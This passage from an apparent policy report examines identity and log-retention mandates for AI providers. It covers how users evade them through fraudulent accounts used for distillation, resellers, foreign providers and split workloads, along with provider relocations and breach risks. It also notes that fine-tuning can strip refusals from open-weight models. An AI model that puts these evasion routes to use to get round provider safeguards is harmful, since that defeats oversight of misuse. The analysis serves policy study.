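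That would have kept her off ChatGPT, or made her use someone else's identity. It's much less clear that it would have saved anyone. She could have used another chatbot, and nobody has shown that she needed one to carry out the attack. Trying to return after a ban might have made OpenAI take her more seriously, but under its rule at the time, trying to open an account would hardly have counted as evidence of an imminent attack.

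OpenAI changed its rule for notifying police instead of the check. It promised to report credible threats even if the user doesn't name a target or a time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The company says that changes it had already made by late February would have led it to refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). A lower threshold will also refer more novelists, role-players and angry teenagers to the police, who will have to decide which of them to visit.

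Since then, Canadian authorities have had two disputes with OpenAI that longer retention would not resolve, because both are about access to records that already exist. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The Canadian Press reported in October that the province's privacy commissioner had ordered OpenAI to produce documents for a separate investigation, and that the company had asked a court to review the order (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

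CIPPIC argues that Parliament's failure was setting no rules for what AI companies must do when their systems detect possible danger. Such rules could require a trained person to review the most serious flags within a day, define when that person must call the police, and protect users from being reported over a single dark joke. They would work with the logs OpenAI already keeps and wouldn't require users to prove their identity.

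## How users get around the mandates

The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ban by opening a second account. Getting past a passport check takes more effort, but sellers already offer ways to do it, and some charge less than the official price. These methods defeat different parts of the mandate.

| Route | What fails | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| False or borrowed identity | The name on the account is not the user's | Anyone willing to deal with criminals; companies, in bulk |
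| Reseller or front company | The provider checks an intermediary | Almost anyone; front companies suit firms |
| Provider in another country | The law does not apply to the provider | Anyone for a chatbot; firms for large amounts of computing |
| Work divided among providers | Each provider's records cover only part of the work | Skilled developers and organised attackers |
| Model on one's own machines | No model provider exists to check identities or keep logs | Anyone for small models; people with a server for the best ones |

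### False and borrowed identities

The largest documented cases are distillation campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

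Later campaigns were larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported, Anthropic published newer figures, attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts.

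At that peak, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day. In the February cases, each account averaged about 670 exchanges over a whole campaign. Limiting each person to one account does less good if each account can carry so much traffic. Very busy accounts ought to stand out, but a programmer's AI agent can also make hundreds of requests in a working day.

Better software may catch forged documents and computer-generated faces, but it helps much less when the document and the face are both genuine. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person, and cites an earlier black market where iris scans sold for under $30 each. At $30 each, 3,500 identities would cost $105,000 and 25,000 would cost $750,000, which is not much for a company of Alibaba's size. A lone fraudster could also afford one, if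 he found an honest seller. The people who pass the checks take a bigger risk, because a buyer can reuse their identities to open bank accounts.

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most. But the networks of fraudulent accounts mix distillation requests with other customers' requests, and replace accounts that are banned. A provider could repeat the selfie check at random times. Someone recruited to pass it on one afternoon would probably fail the later checks, but honest users would have to keep taking selfies too.

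Some members of Congress want to punish the companies behind the accounts. Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and list those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). A House committee approved the bill 43–0 in April (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*).

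To impose sanctions, the government must be able to identify a culprit with some confidence. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) recommends a higher standard of evidence, a narrower definition of the offence and protection for legitimate research. Even with those changes, the bill would do little to stop a fraudster who uses a single borrowed passport.

### Resellers and front companies

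Someone who doesn't want to borrow an identity can buy access from a person who already has accounts. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. The summary of *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of more than 10,800 servers, not the 80,000 in the headline, so the market is evidently large but its size is uncertain.

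Most of the customers are probably not dangerous. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay only a tenth of the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit discounts and, in some cases, stolen credit cards. Some secretly substitute a cheaper model. When researchers at Germany's CISPA centre audited 17 of these services, what was sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with 84 per cent for the official version. Chinese developers also say that some resellers make their profit mainly by selling customers' prompts and the models' answers as training data, though nobody has established how common this is.

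Buying from a reseller doesn't cost a criminal more than buying from the provider, but it exposes his prompts to a stranger who might sell them or blackmail him, and he can't be sure which model wrote his exploit.

A duty to supervise resellers, like the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, could work for resellers that risk losing a contract. It wouldn't work for the tenants in Beijing, because the model provider doesn't know that they are resellers. The provider's log would still contain the prompts, but under the wrong customer's name. Qian says that if the provider bans the account, a replacement can be running within hours. Feldman and two co-authors argue that the US government has the tools to go after the resellers. It would probably need Chinese help to shut down the ones in Beijing, though, and Qian thinks the Chinese government has little interest in keeping its developers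 away from American models.

Large companies can buy through foreign subsidiaries, sometimes openly. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese report relaying the Financial Times, says OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal, although the rules denied the subsidiaries access to a few of the strongest models.

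Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve such subsidiaries under a rule that excludes any customer more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it doesn't serve. The rule is easy to apply when the company register lists Alibaba, but it fails when the register lists a local lawyer secretly acting for someone else. The 2012 experiment with company-formation firms showed that front companies were not hard to get.

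### Providers in other countries

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. US export controls prevented the company from buying those chips for use in China, but renting them in Indonesia was legal. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, using all of them for a year would cost about $60 million, so only well-funded companies could take this route.

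US officials have mostly described the practice in general terms. House Select Committee investigators studying competition with China count dependence on foreign cloud computing among China's weaknesses, and say that gaps in US policy and enforcement have kept the US from fully exploiting that weakness. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists remote access to foreign hardware and chip smuggling among the ways Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power.

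A Blackwell chip in this kind of server has a total processing performance of about 40,000, so 2,300 of them come to some 92 million. That is more than seven times the threshold in the export rule of November 2026, so the supply of chips for such a customer would now need a licence. The training threshold that Egan and Heim proposed would have been much less use here. If each chip delivered $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, the cluster would need

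$$\frac{10^{26}}{2{,}300\times10^{15}} \approx 4.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 500 days, to reach it.

The new rule depends on what the data centre's operator knows, so a restricted company now has a reason to rent through a front company. This is slower and riskier than signing the contract directly, and an operator that discovers the arrangement may cut off access during a training run.

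Someone who only wants to chat can easily switch to a foreign provider. An American who objects to showing OpenAI a passport, for example, could open an account with a foreign chatbot that doesn't ask for one. A government can apply its law to every company that serves its residents and block those that refuse to comply. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. A determined user can still reach a blocked service through a virtual private network, which makes the connection appear to come from another country. Providers may also move out of countries with strict rules.

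### Work divided among providers

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that a customer refused by one compute provider can divide the work among several providers or countries. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests, but it does worse when the training is spread over several providers. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work.

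There seems to be no documented case of a developer splitting a training run to avoid an identity check, which is unsurprising given how few such checks have been in force. Developers have split runs for other reasons. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, using chips from about 30 contributors across three continents. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about $6\times10^{22}$ operations, less than a thousandth of $10^{26}$.

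Splitting a much larger run is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging results, and connections between distant data centres are far slower than those inside one. Experiments and test runs are easier to move, since they don't have to run together. If a project needs $3\times10^{26}$ operations and the final training run takes $0.9\times10^{26}$ of them, the developer could do that run with one provider and split the rest equally among three others. No provider would handle more than $0.9\times10^{26}$ operations, so none would have to check the customer.

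A developer might not need to split the work if its model uses more computing on each answer, for example by trying a problem many times, an approach Ansari discusses. A capability that would otherwise take $10^{26}$ operations of training might then need only $10^{24}$.

Users of finished models can divide their work too. The networks Anthropic describes spread requests across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. An attacker could also use separate accounts to ask for harmless-looking parts of a plan, which Qian notes is much harder to detect than thousands of nearly identical prompts.

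Providers can counter this by comparing records, and some already do. In some of the February cases, companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped Anthropic identify the culprits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also cooperate against distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But Just Security calls fear of antitrust law a central reason AI developers don't work together more on security.

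The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would protect companies that share information about threats such as distillation. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that they qualified for the protection. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

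Sharing works only among the companies that take part, so a user who splits up a project would probably send one piece to a small foreign provider that stays out, to hide it from them. If providers pooled the names and prompts of ordinary customers to catch a few distillers, they would create the combined database that the European courts have warned about.

### Models on one's own machines

In August 2025, the security company ESET found ransomware that used a small open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to write its attack scripts. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. As far as anyone knew, no criminal had used it, but it showed that malware can use a language model without sending a request to OpenAI or any other model provider. It is hard to say how often criminals do this, because no provider has logs of it.

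A model of that size runs on a good home computer. The strongest open-weight models normally need a server with several data-centre chips, far too few to trigger a compute check. A small criminal group can rent such a server for a few tens of dollars an hour, and a company can buy one.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) compared their benchmark scores and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

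An identity check on closed models therefore delays misuse, and the length of the delay depends on the capability. Suppose a company releases a model in January that is much better than its predecessors at breaking into networks, and offers the dangerous functions only to verified users. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the same interval in cyber capability, anyone can download a comparable model by about the end of July. Seven months is long enough for software companies to find and fix many of the flaws, provided they get access to the model early. The check does not delay the use of AI for phishing emails, because open-weight models already write them well.

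The delay's value against biological weapons is harder to judge. Neither Raschka nor Epoch AI's cyber estimate measures the gap in biology, and developing new vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment usually take longer than six months. A delay of that length might still matter to a government already preparing for a particular threat.

The first route also affects the last. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of secretly copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. If that is right, fraudulent accounts helped to produce a model that anyone could then use. How much they helped is unclear, because Moonshot also has capable engineers and its own data. But better checks against distillation might lengthen the delay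 for every other kind of misuse, which is a reason to adopt them apart from protecting Anthropic's profits.

Governments have few good ways to control the models themselves. An American or European ban on releasing weights would not bind a developer in Beijing, and nobody can recall files that people have already copied. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the files can undo much of this with some further training, known as fine-tuning.

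### Which offenders the checks still stop

Supporters of mandates can reply that many offenders are careless, and the evidence supports them. DeepSeek employs some of the best AI engineers in China, yet Anthropic says it traced the company's fraudulent accounts to specific researchers. Accounts in that campaign shared payment methods. In Moonshot's case, technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Someone without such expertise, such as a man angry with his neighbour, will probably leave more traces.

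Making the mandates harder to get around works best against people who act on impulse or need a model only once. Most of them will use the app already on their phone. The estimate that phone-data retention reduced theft is consistent with this, though it is shaky and concerns a different crime.

Professional fraudsters already buy stolen cards and identities, so one more check would stop only their least profitable scams, which may also be the most numerous. For example, if a verified account costs $30 and the provider closes it after a day, a scam that earns $20 a day from each account loses money, while one that earns $2,000 is still profitable.

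Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the published cases, a distillation campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards and compulsory logs. Those measures may have deterred offenders, but the models were also new, and the general public could use Fable for only a small part of that period.

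Rival AI companies and governments have much more to gain and can afford any of the routes. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling the use of finished models and finds that 15 already have a working commercial basis. They work only if the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to evade control. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

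A government spy with an account at an American company is in a weaker position than a state with its own servers, because the company can read the logs and close the account. Anthropic did this with the Chinese state-sponsored group it caught in September 2025.

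## Providers that leave, relocate or redesign their service

Providers can respond to a mandate by complying, ending service in the country, moving their servers or headquarters abroad, or redesigning the service so that it has no records worth keeping. Companies threaten to leave much more often than they actually leave, and many that have nominally left a country still serve customers there.

The best-documented cases involve email, messaging and virtual private networks (VPNs). There are few AI cases because AI companies have faced few mandates of this kind.

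### VPN companies in India

CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, issued its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* on 28 April 2022. The directions require data centres, cloud companies and VPN providers to record each customer's validated name, address and phone number, along with their network addresses, ownership and reason for hiring the service. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions also require companies of every kind to keep system logs for 180 days and store them in India.

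Many VPN companies promise customers that they keep no record of who used which network address. ExpressVPN (2022) announced on 2 June that it was removing its Indian servers. Its servers run entirely in working memory, which is erased when the power goes off, and the company doubted that Indian data centres could accommodate this under India's new rules. NordVPN, Hide.me and others also shut down their Indian servers, according to TechRadar's *Any VPN with servers in India must now store activity logs* (2022). The government postponed the deadline for VPN companies from late June to 25 September.

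ExpressVPN and Proton VPN moved their servers out of India but continued to serve the country, and their customers mostly stayed. Someone in Delhi who selects "India (via Singapore)" in ExpressVPN's app still gets an Indian network address, but from a server in Singapore. Proton VPN's *We replaced VPN servers in India to keep your data private* (2022) describes the same arrangement.

The move didn't clearly free them from the rules, because CERT-In's guidance also covered foreign companies serving Indian users, but it made the rules much harder to enforce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that CERT-In is a coordinating body and can rely only on the general penalty in India's technology law, which Proton VPN gives as up to a year in prison. That is little threat to a company with no staff or machines in the country. The government has some influence through app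 stores, and around the start of 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after official orders.

Indian police probably lost few records when these companies removed their servers from India, since the companies had kept almost none. But an investigator who traces an attack to an apparently Indian address may now need help from Singapore to examine the machine.

A small Indian company could not respond as easily as ExpressVPN, which only had to give up some servers. SnTHostings, which sells hosting and VPN services, challenged the rules in the Delhi High Court in September 2022. It argued that they violated the rights to privacy and to do business, and went beyond CERT-In's powers. The government replied that "only the unscrupulous elements" would hesitate to give basic identity information, according to MediaNama's *Summary* (2022). *Delhi HC issues notice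 in SnTHosting’s challenge to legality of CERT-In’s Directions* calls the rules an existential crisis for the company.

India's rules have no size threshold and cover cloud companies, so anyone renting out AI chips there already has to record roughly the information Egan and Heim wanted recorded about the very largest customers. The rules drove out VPN servers, but they do not seem to have driven out any major cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google kept their Indian data centres and have since announced large expansions.

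### Proton's AI assistant

Proton, a Geneva company best known for encrypted email, began moving before any new duty existed. In January 2025 the Swiss government proposed a stricter surveillance ordinance. According to CyberInsider, services with at least 5,000 users would have to identify them, keep the identity data until six months after the service ended, and decrypt communications if they held the keys. Companies with more than a million users or 100 million francs in annual revenue would also have to support live interception. heise online's *Surveillance* adds that services above the lower threshold would have to store network addresses and port numbers for six months. Users could identify themselves with a copy of an ID or driving licence, or at least a phone number.

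Proton launched its AI assistant, Lumo, in July 2025 and put the servers in Germany. It blamed Switzerland's proposed surveillance ordinance and said that most of its physical infrastructure would follow. On 14 August it told CyberInsider that it was moving only some infrastructure, that its headquarters would stay in Geneva, and that it would decide about leaving once the law was settled. Tom's Guide's *Proton refuses to be 'held hostage' by controversial Swiss surveillance law* reports that the EU investment is worth more than €100 million and that Proton was also spending 100 million francs on facilities in Norway.

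Proton's Lumo seems to be the only AI service a company has placed abroad because of a planned identification and retention law. It was fairly easy to move because it was new and runs open-weight models on Proton's own servers.

As long as Proton is a Swiss company, it remains subject to Swiss law even if its servers are in Germany. In 2021 a Swiss order required it to record the IP address of a French climate activist, although it didn't normally log addresses, and a court can issue similar orders for the German servers. The move makes more sense as preparation for leaving Switzerland, since Proton could later transfer the company abroad without having to rebuild Lumo at the same time. Germany may not offer lasting protection either, because the EU may adopt its own retention law.

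Switzerland has so far lost investment and has not yet obtained any records. Internet Society's *Switzerland’s Privacy and Encryption Under Attack* (2025) reports that public consultation on the ordinance ended on 6 May 2025. More than a year later, Bilanz's *Datenschutz* (2026), a commentary in a Swiss business magazine, still described the extension as a plan and warned that the damage would be irreparable. In September, *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry* (Zhang, 2026) described a continuing conflict between policing and the privacy industry.

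### Lavabit's closure

Lavabit, a Texas email service with about 400,000 users, shut down. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for metadata on one account, widely understood to be Edward Snowden's. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the FBI got a warrant for the private keys that protected every user's connection to the service. Those keys would have let the FBI read any customer's password as it arrived.

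Levison offered to write software that would collect only the metadata of the one account, but the government rejected this because it wanted the data in real time and under its own control. He first handed over the keys as 11 pages of tiny print. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did on 7 August. He closed Lavabit the next day. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014.

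When Ladar Levison shut down Lavabit in August 2013, his customers lost their email accounts without warning, though he briefly reopened the site that October so they could download their data. The FBI had the encryption keys but no new traffic to decrypt, and it would probably have learned more about its suspect by accepting Levison's earlier offer to record the suspect's metadata himself.

The case shows that a company may close when it can't help investigators with one account without exposing all the others. It doesn't show that data retention drives companies out of business, because the order concerned one suspect and was not a retention mandate. A gag order also prevented Levison from telling his customers why he was closing.

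### Signal's threats and the Canadian bill

Signal, the encrypted messaging app, has repeatedly said it would leave a country rather than weaken its service. In February 2023 its president, Meredith Whittaker, said it would "absolutely, 100% walk" from Britain if the Online Safety Bill forced it to undermine encryption. Parliament passed the bill, but Signal stayed. Ministers had said the regulator would not order companies to scan messages until this was technically feasible. In 2025 Signal made similar statements about a Swedish proposal to make messaging services store messages and an EU proposal to make them scan messages.

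Its latest dispute is over Canada's Bill C-22, which the government introduced on 12 March (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-22*, 2026). The original version allowed the government to require metadata, including location data, to be kept for up to a year (Global News, *Your metadata may be kept for a year under lawful access bill*). The House passed the bill on 18 June with a six-month limit.

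The retention clause, section 5(2)(d) of the new Act within the bill, lets the cabinet require "core providers" to retain categories of metadata, but imposes no retention duty by itself. The cabinet will decide later who those providers are. The text published by the Parliament of Canada excludes message content, web browsing history and social media activity, and permits retention only of categories that the cabinet considers essential for effective and timely investigations.

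The minister of public safety could impose the same duties on any other electronic service for up to two years at a time, if the Intelligence Commissioner approves. A company that received such an order would normally have to keep it secret, and could face a penalty of up to $250,000 a day for disobeying it. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) argues that the retention rules could reach cloud computing, social media and online games. If so, they could probably reach a chatbot company too.

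The Senate passed the bill with amendments on 3 December, so it had to go back to the House. One amendment would require the cabinet to be satisfied that every obligation it imposes by regulation is necessary and proportionate. *Removing the Guardrails* (Geist, 2026) reports that on 4 December the government gave notice that it would reject this requirement for regulations and keep a similar test only for ministerial orders. As of 5 December, the bill was not yet law.

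Signal's vice-president for strategy, Udbhav Tiwari, reminded lawmakers in October that the company would not comply (Nichols, 2026, *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won't comply*). The shorter retention period had not changed its position, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal*. Global News' *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill* reports that the search company DuckDuckGo and several VPN providers are also considering leaving. DuckDuckGo runs Duck.ai, which forwards prompts to other companies' AI models without the user's network address, so its departure could also take an AI service out of Canada.

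None of these companies appears to have left Canada over the bill, which they cannot disobey until it becomes law. Threatening to leave is easy, and it is good advertising for a company that sells privacy. It may also work. VPN companies were already making such threats before the House cut the maximum period in half, but privacy experts were also attacking the longer period, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

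The police mainly want records from telephone companies, which can't move abroad because they need masts in Canada. An RCMP official gave the example of a kidnapping investigation that is a week old when the operator keeps data for only three days. A mandate would help in such cases whether or not Signal stayed. If Signal left, the police would lose very little evidence, because the company has almost none to give them, but Canadians who rely on it would lose a secure way to talk.

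### When redesign stops working

Signal has answered American subpoenas with little more than the dates when an account was created and last connected. In 2017 it emerged that Turkish investigators had seized an ExpressVPN server in a murder inquiry and found no useful logs. Both companies could obey the law and still protect their users, because an ordinary production order covers only records that exist.

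A retention mandate can require a company to create records it doesn't already keep, so whether a provider can still avoid retention by redesigning its service depends on the statute's wording. In Canada, Senator Colin Deacon proposed limiting retention to metadata that providers already collect, which would have left Signal with almost nothing to keep. The Senate rejected the proposal 38 to 32. Geist writes that officials have confirmed they want providers to keep data that the providers don't collect or retain today.

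Companies may still have one defence, because a core provider need not obey a regulation that would force it to introduce a "systemic vulnerability". Signal could argue that a new archive of its users' contacts is such a vulnerability. But the government also plans to drop the Senate's attempt to clarify that term.

An AI service is harder to redesign than a messaging app, because a messaging server can forward a message without reading it, while a model has to process a prompt to answer it. A provider can run the model on the user's own device or use confidential computing. In the second approach, the user's device checks a signed statement of which software the server is running, then encrypts the prompt so that only that software can read it. The server answers the prompt and then erases it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works roughly like this, and also sends requests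 through another company's relay to hide the user's network address.

With this design, Apple would have no prompts to hand over if the police asked for last week's. If a law required Apple to keep network addresses for six months, it would have to undo part of the design or withdraw the service. Anthropic and OpenAI would face a similar problem with the customer-held logs they are developing for businesses if a mandate required the provider to hold the text.

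### Do companies that stay gain customers?

There seem to be no reliable figures on whether compliant VPN companies gained customers in India. A large shift to them is unlikely, since the companies that removed their servers kept selling to Indians. Lavabit's users had to find another email service, but they were too few to affect the market.

The best evidence comes from the GDPR, which also brought new compliance work. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, analytics and similar services. A week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, which raised market concentration by 17 per cent. Most of the effect was gone by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising,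 which regulators were watching most closely.

The GDPR mostly restricts data collection, while a retention mandate requires companies to keep data, so the two are only loosely comparable. Still, both favor companies that already have lawyers and compliance staff. If small AI services stopped serving a country, some of their users would probably switch to OpenAI or Google, but users would have little reason to switch if the services only moved their servers.

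### Which AI companies could move

A company that hosts open-weight models can move in an afternoon. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or a little over two hours. The company can rent chips in the new country, and users will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second before an answer that takes several seconds to write.

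Such a company still depends on the businesses that rent it chips. In India, the VPN company Windscribe planned to keep its servers unless its hosting providers forced it out. A government could similarly make compute providers cut off AI services that ignore a mandate, but only at data centres it can reach. It could also target app stores and payment companies. A small service that works in a browser and accepts cryptocurrency would be hard to stop, though many ordinary users would never find it.

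Large providers have much more reason to comply. They and their suppliers have spent billions on data centres, and they need local staff and contracts with banks, hospitals and governments, which would not buy from a company that was openly breaking the law. The big cloud companies' decision to stay in India is consistent with this. Under a duty like the Indian one, Google would probably collect the records, as it does now.

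A large company can still withdraw a single product. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users and returned about four weeks later with an age declaration and clearer privacy options. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the closest AI example of products withdrawn because of an identity requirement. Neither company left a market permanently, and neither case involved a retention mandate.

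For the police, what matters is how many suspects follow the providers that leave. Suppose they send 950 requests a year to large AI companies, which can answer 80 per cent of them, and 50 to small ones, which can answer half. That gives 785 answers. A mandate raises the large companies' rate to 90 per cent, but all the small ones move abroad and stop answering. If no suspects switch, the police get 855 answers, a clear improvement. If $x$ suspects switch from a large company to one that has left, the gain disappears when

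$$0.9\,(950-x) = 785,\qquad x\approx 78.$$

So the mandate would leave the police worse off if more than about 8 per cent of the large companies' suspects switched. The percentages are invented, but police forces and AI companies could replace them with real ones. The calculation also counts every request equally, but a suspect who plans a serious crime for months is more likely to switch than one who sends a threat in anger.

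## What the mandates cost lawful users

Almost no one covered by a mandate will ever be a suspect. But someone who only wants help with a contract may have her passport scan stolen, avoid asking a question she is entitled to ask, or be unable to get an account. Some of these harms come from the identity check, some come from the stored log, and some arise only when a company links the two.

### Stolen passports and leaked chats

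In September 2025, hackers stole photos of identity documents that users had sent to Discord, a chat platform. Discord said about 70,000 users were affected, while the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord said the breach happened at 5CA, a customer support contractor (Fortune, 2026). 5CA had the photos because it reviewed appeals about age checks, so many of the victims were probably people who thought Discord had got their age wrong. Anyone wrongly rejected by an automatic check faces the same extra risk, because the company must keep their document until a person reviews it.

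How many documents a thief can take depends mainly on how long the company keeps them. When Discord later tried out Persona, which also checks identities for Anthropic, it said the data might stay in storage for up to seven days. A company that checks 10,000 people a day would then hold

$$10{,}000\times 7 = 70{,}000$$

people's documents at any time. If it kept them for five years, it would hold more than 18 million.

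Chat logs have leaked too. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. A year later, 404 Media reported that the app Chat & Ask AI, which resells access to other companies' models, had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Researchers found both databases, and nobody has shown that criminals accessed them first. Both companies collected the chats without a retention mandate, but a mandate would have forced them to keep even the chats that users had deleted.

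Systems that give police access to data also attract spies. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into at least nine American telephone companies. The hackers stole call records, listened to some calls of people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. China could use the wiretap information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. An AI provider's system for answering police requests would be a similar target.

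Data breaches often expose old records. In April 2024, criminals stole AT&T's records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. The records were mostly from May to October 2022, so AT&T would have lost far less if it had deleted such records after six months. But a retention mandate normally sets a minimum period, and it protects users from this kind of theft only if it also sets a maximum.

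The most damaging leaks reveal both who someone is and what they said, because the combination can be used for blackmail as well as fraud. Tea, an American app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, asked new users for a selfie or identity document. In July 2025, about 13,000 of these images leaked. The company said it had kept them to meet law-enforcement requirements on cyberbullying. A researcher then found that more than 1.1 million private messages were also exposed, some about abortions and affairs.

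Defenders of mandates can reply that AI companies already store chats and payment details, and that a specialist may protect passports better than a chatbot start-up would. This argument is fair for a ChatGPT user who pays by card and never deletes anything, but weaker for someone who uses a free account under a nickname, because the mandate would create most of her risk.

### Questions people stop asking

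A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear that someone will record it or hold it against them. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about PRISM, a US programme that collected data from internet companies.

Jon Penney, a legal scholar, tested whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English articles that matched a US government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after:

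$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\beta_2 D_t+\beta_3 P_t+\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $D_t$ is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, and $P_t$ is the number of months since the revelations. A negative $\beta_2$ indicates a sudden drop, and $\beta_3$ measures any change in the monthly trend.

Views of Wikipedia's terrorism-related articles fell immediately by 995,085, about a third of the total for May 2013. But two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, which distorted the trend lines. Without that article, views fell by 693,617, or 24 per cent, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent at the same time, which leaves about 9 percentage points, or 260,000 views a month, that might be specific to terrorism.

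The long decline is less convincing than the sudden drop. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's method but notes that he counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were gradually moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole cover all devices, so the two trends aren't comparable. The gradual move to phones can't easily explain the sudden drop. However, the Boston Marathon bombing in April and the murder of a soldier in London in May had probably raised interest in terrorism just before the drop, and a return to normal would look much like a chilling effect. Penney tried to strengthen his case with comparison groups of articles about security agencies and infrastructure.

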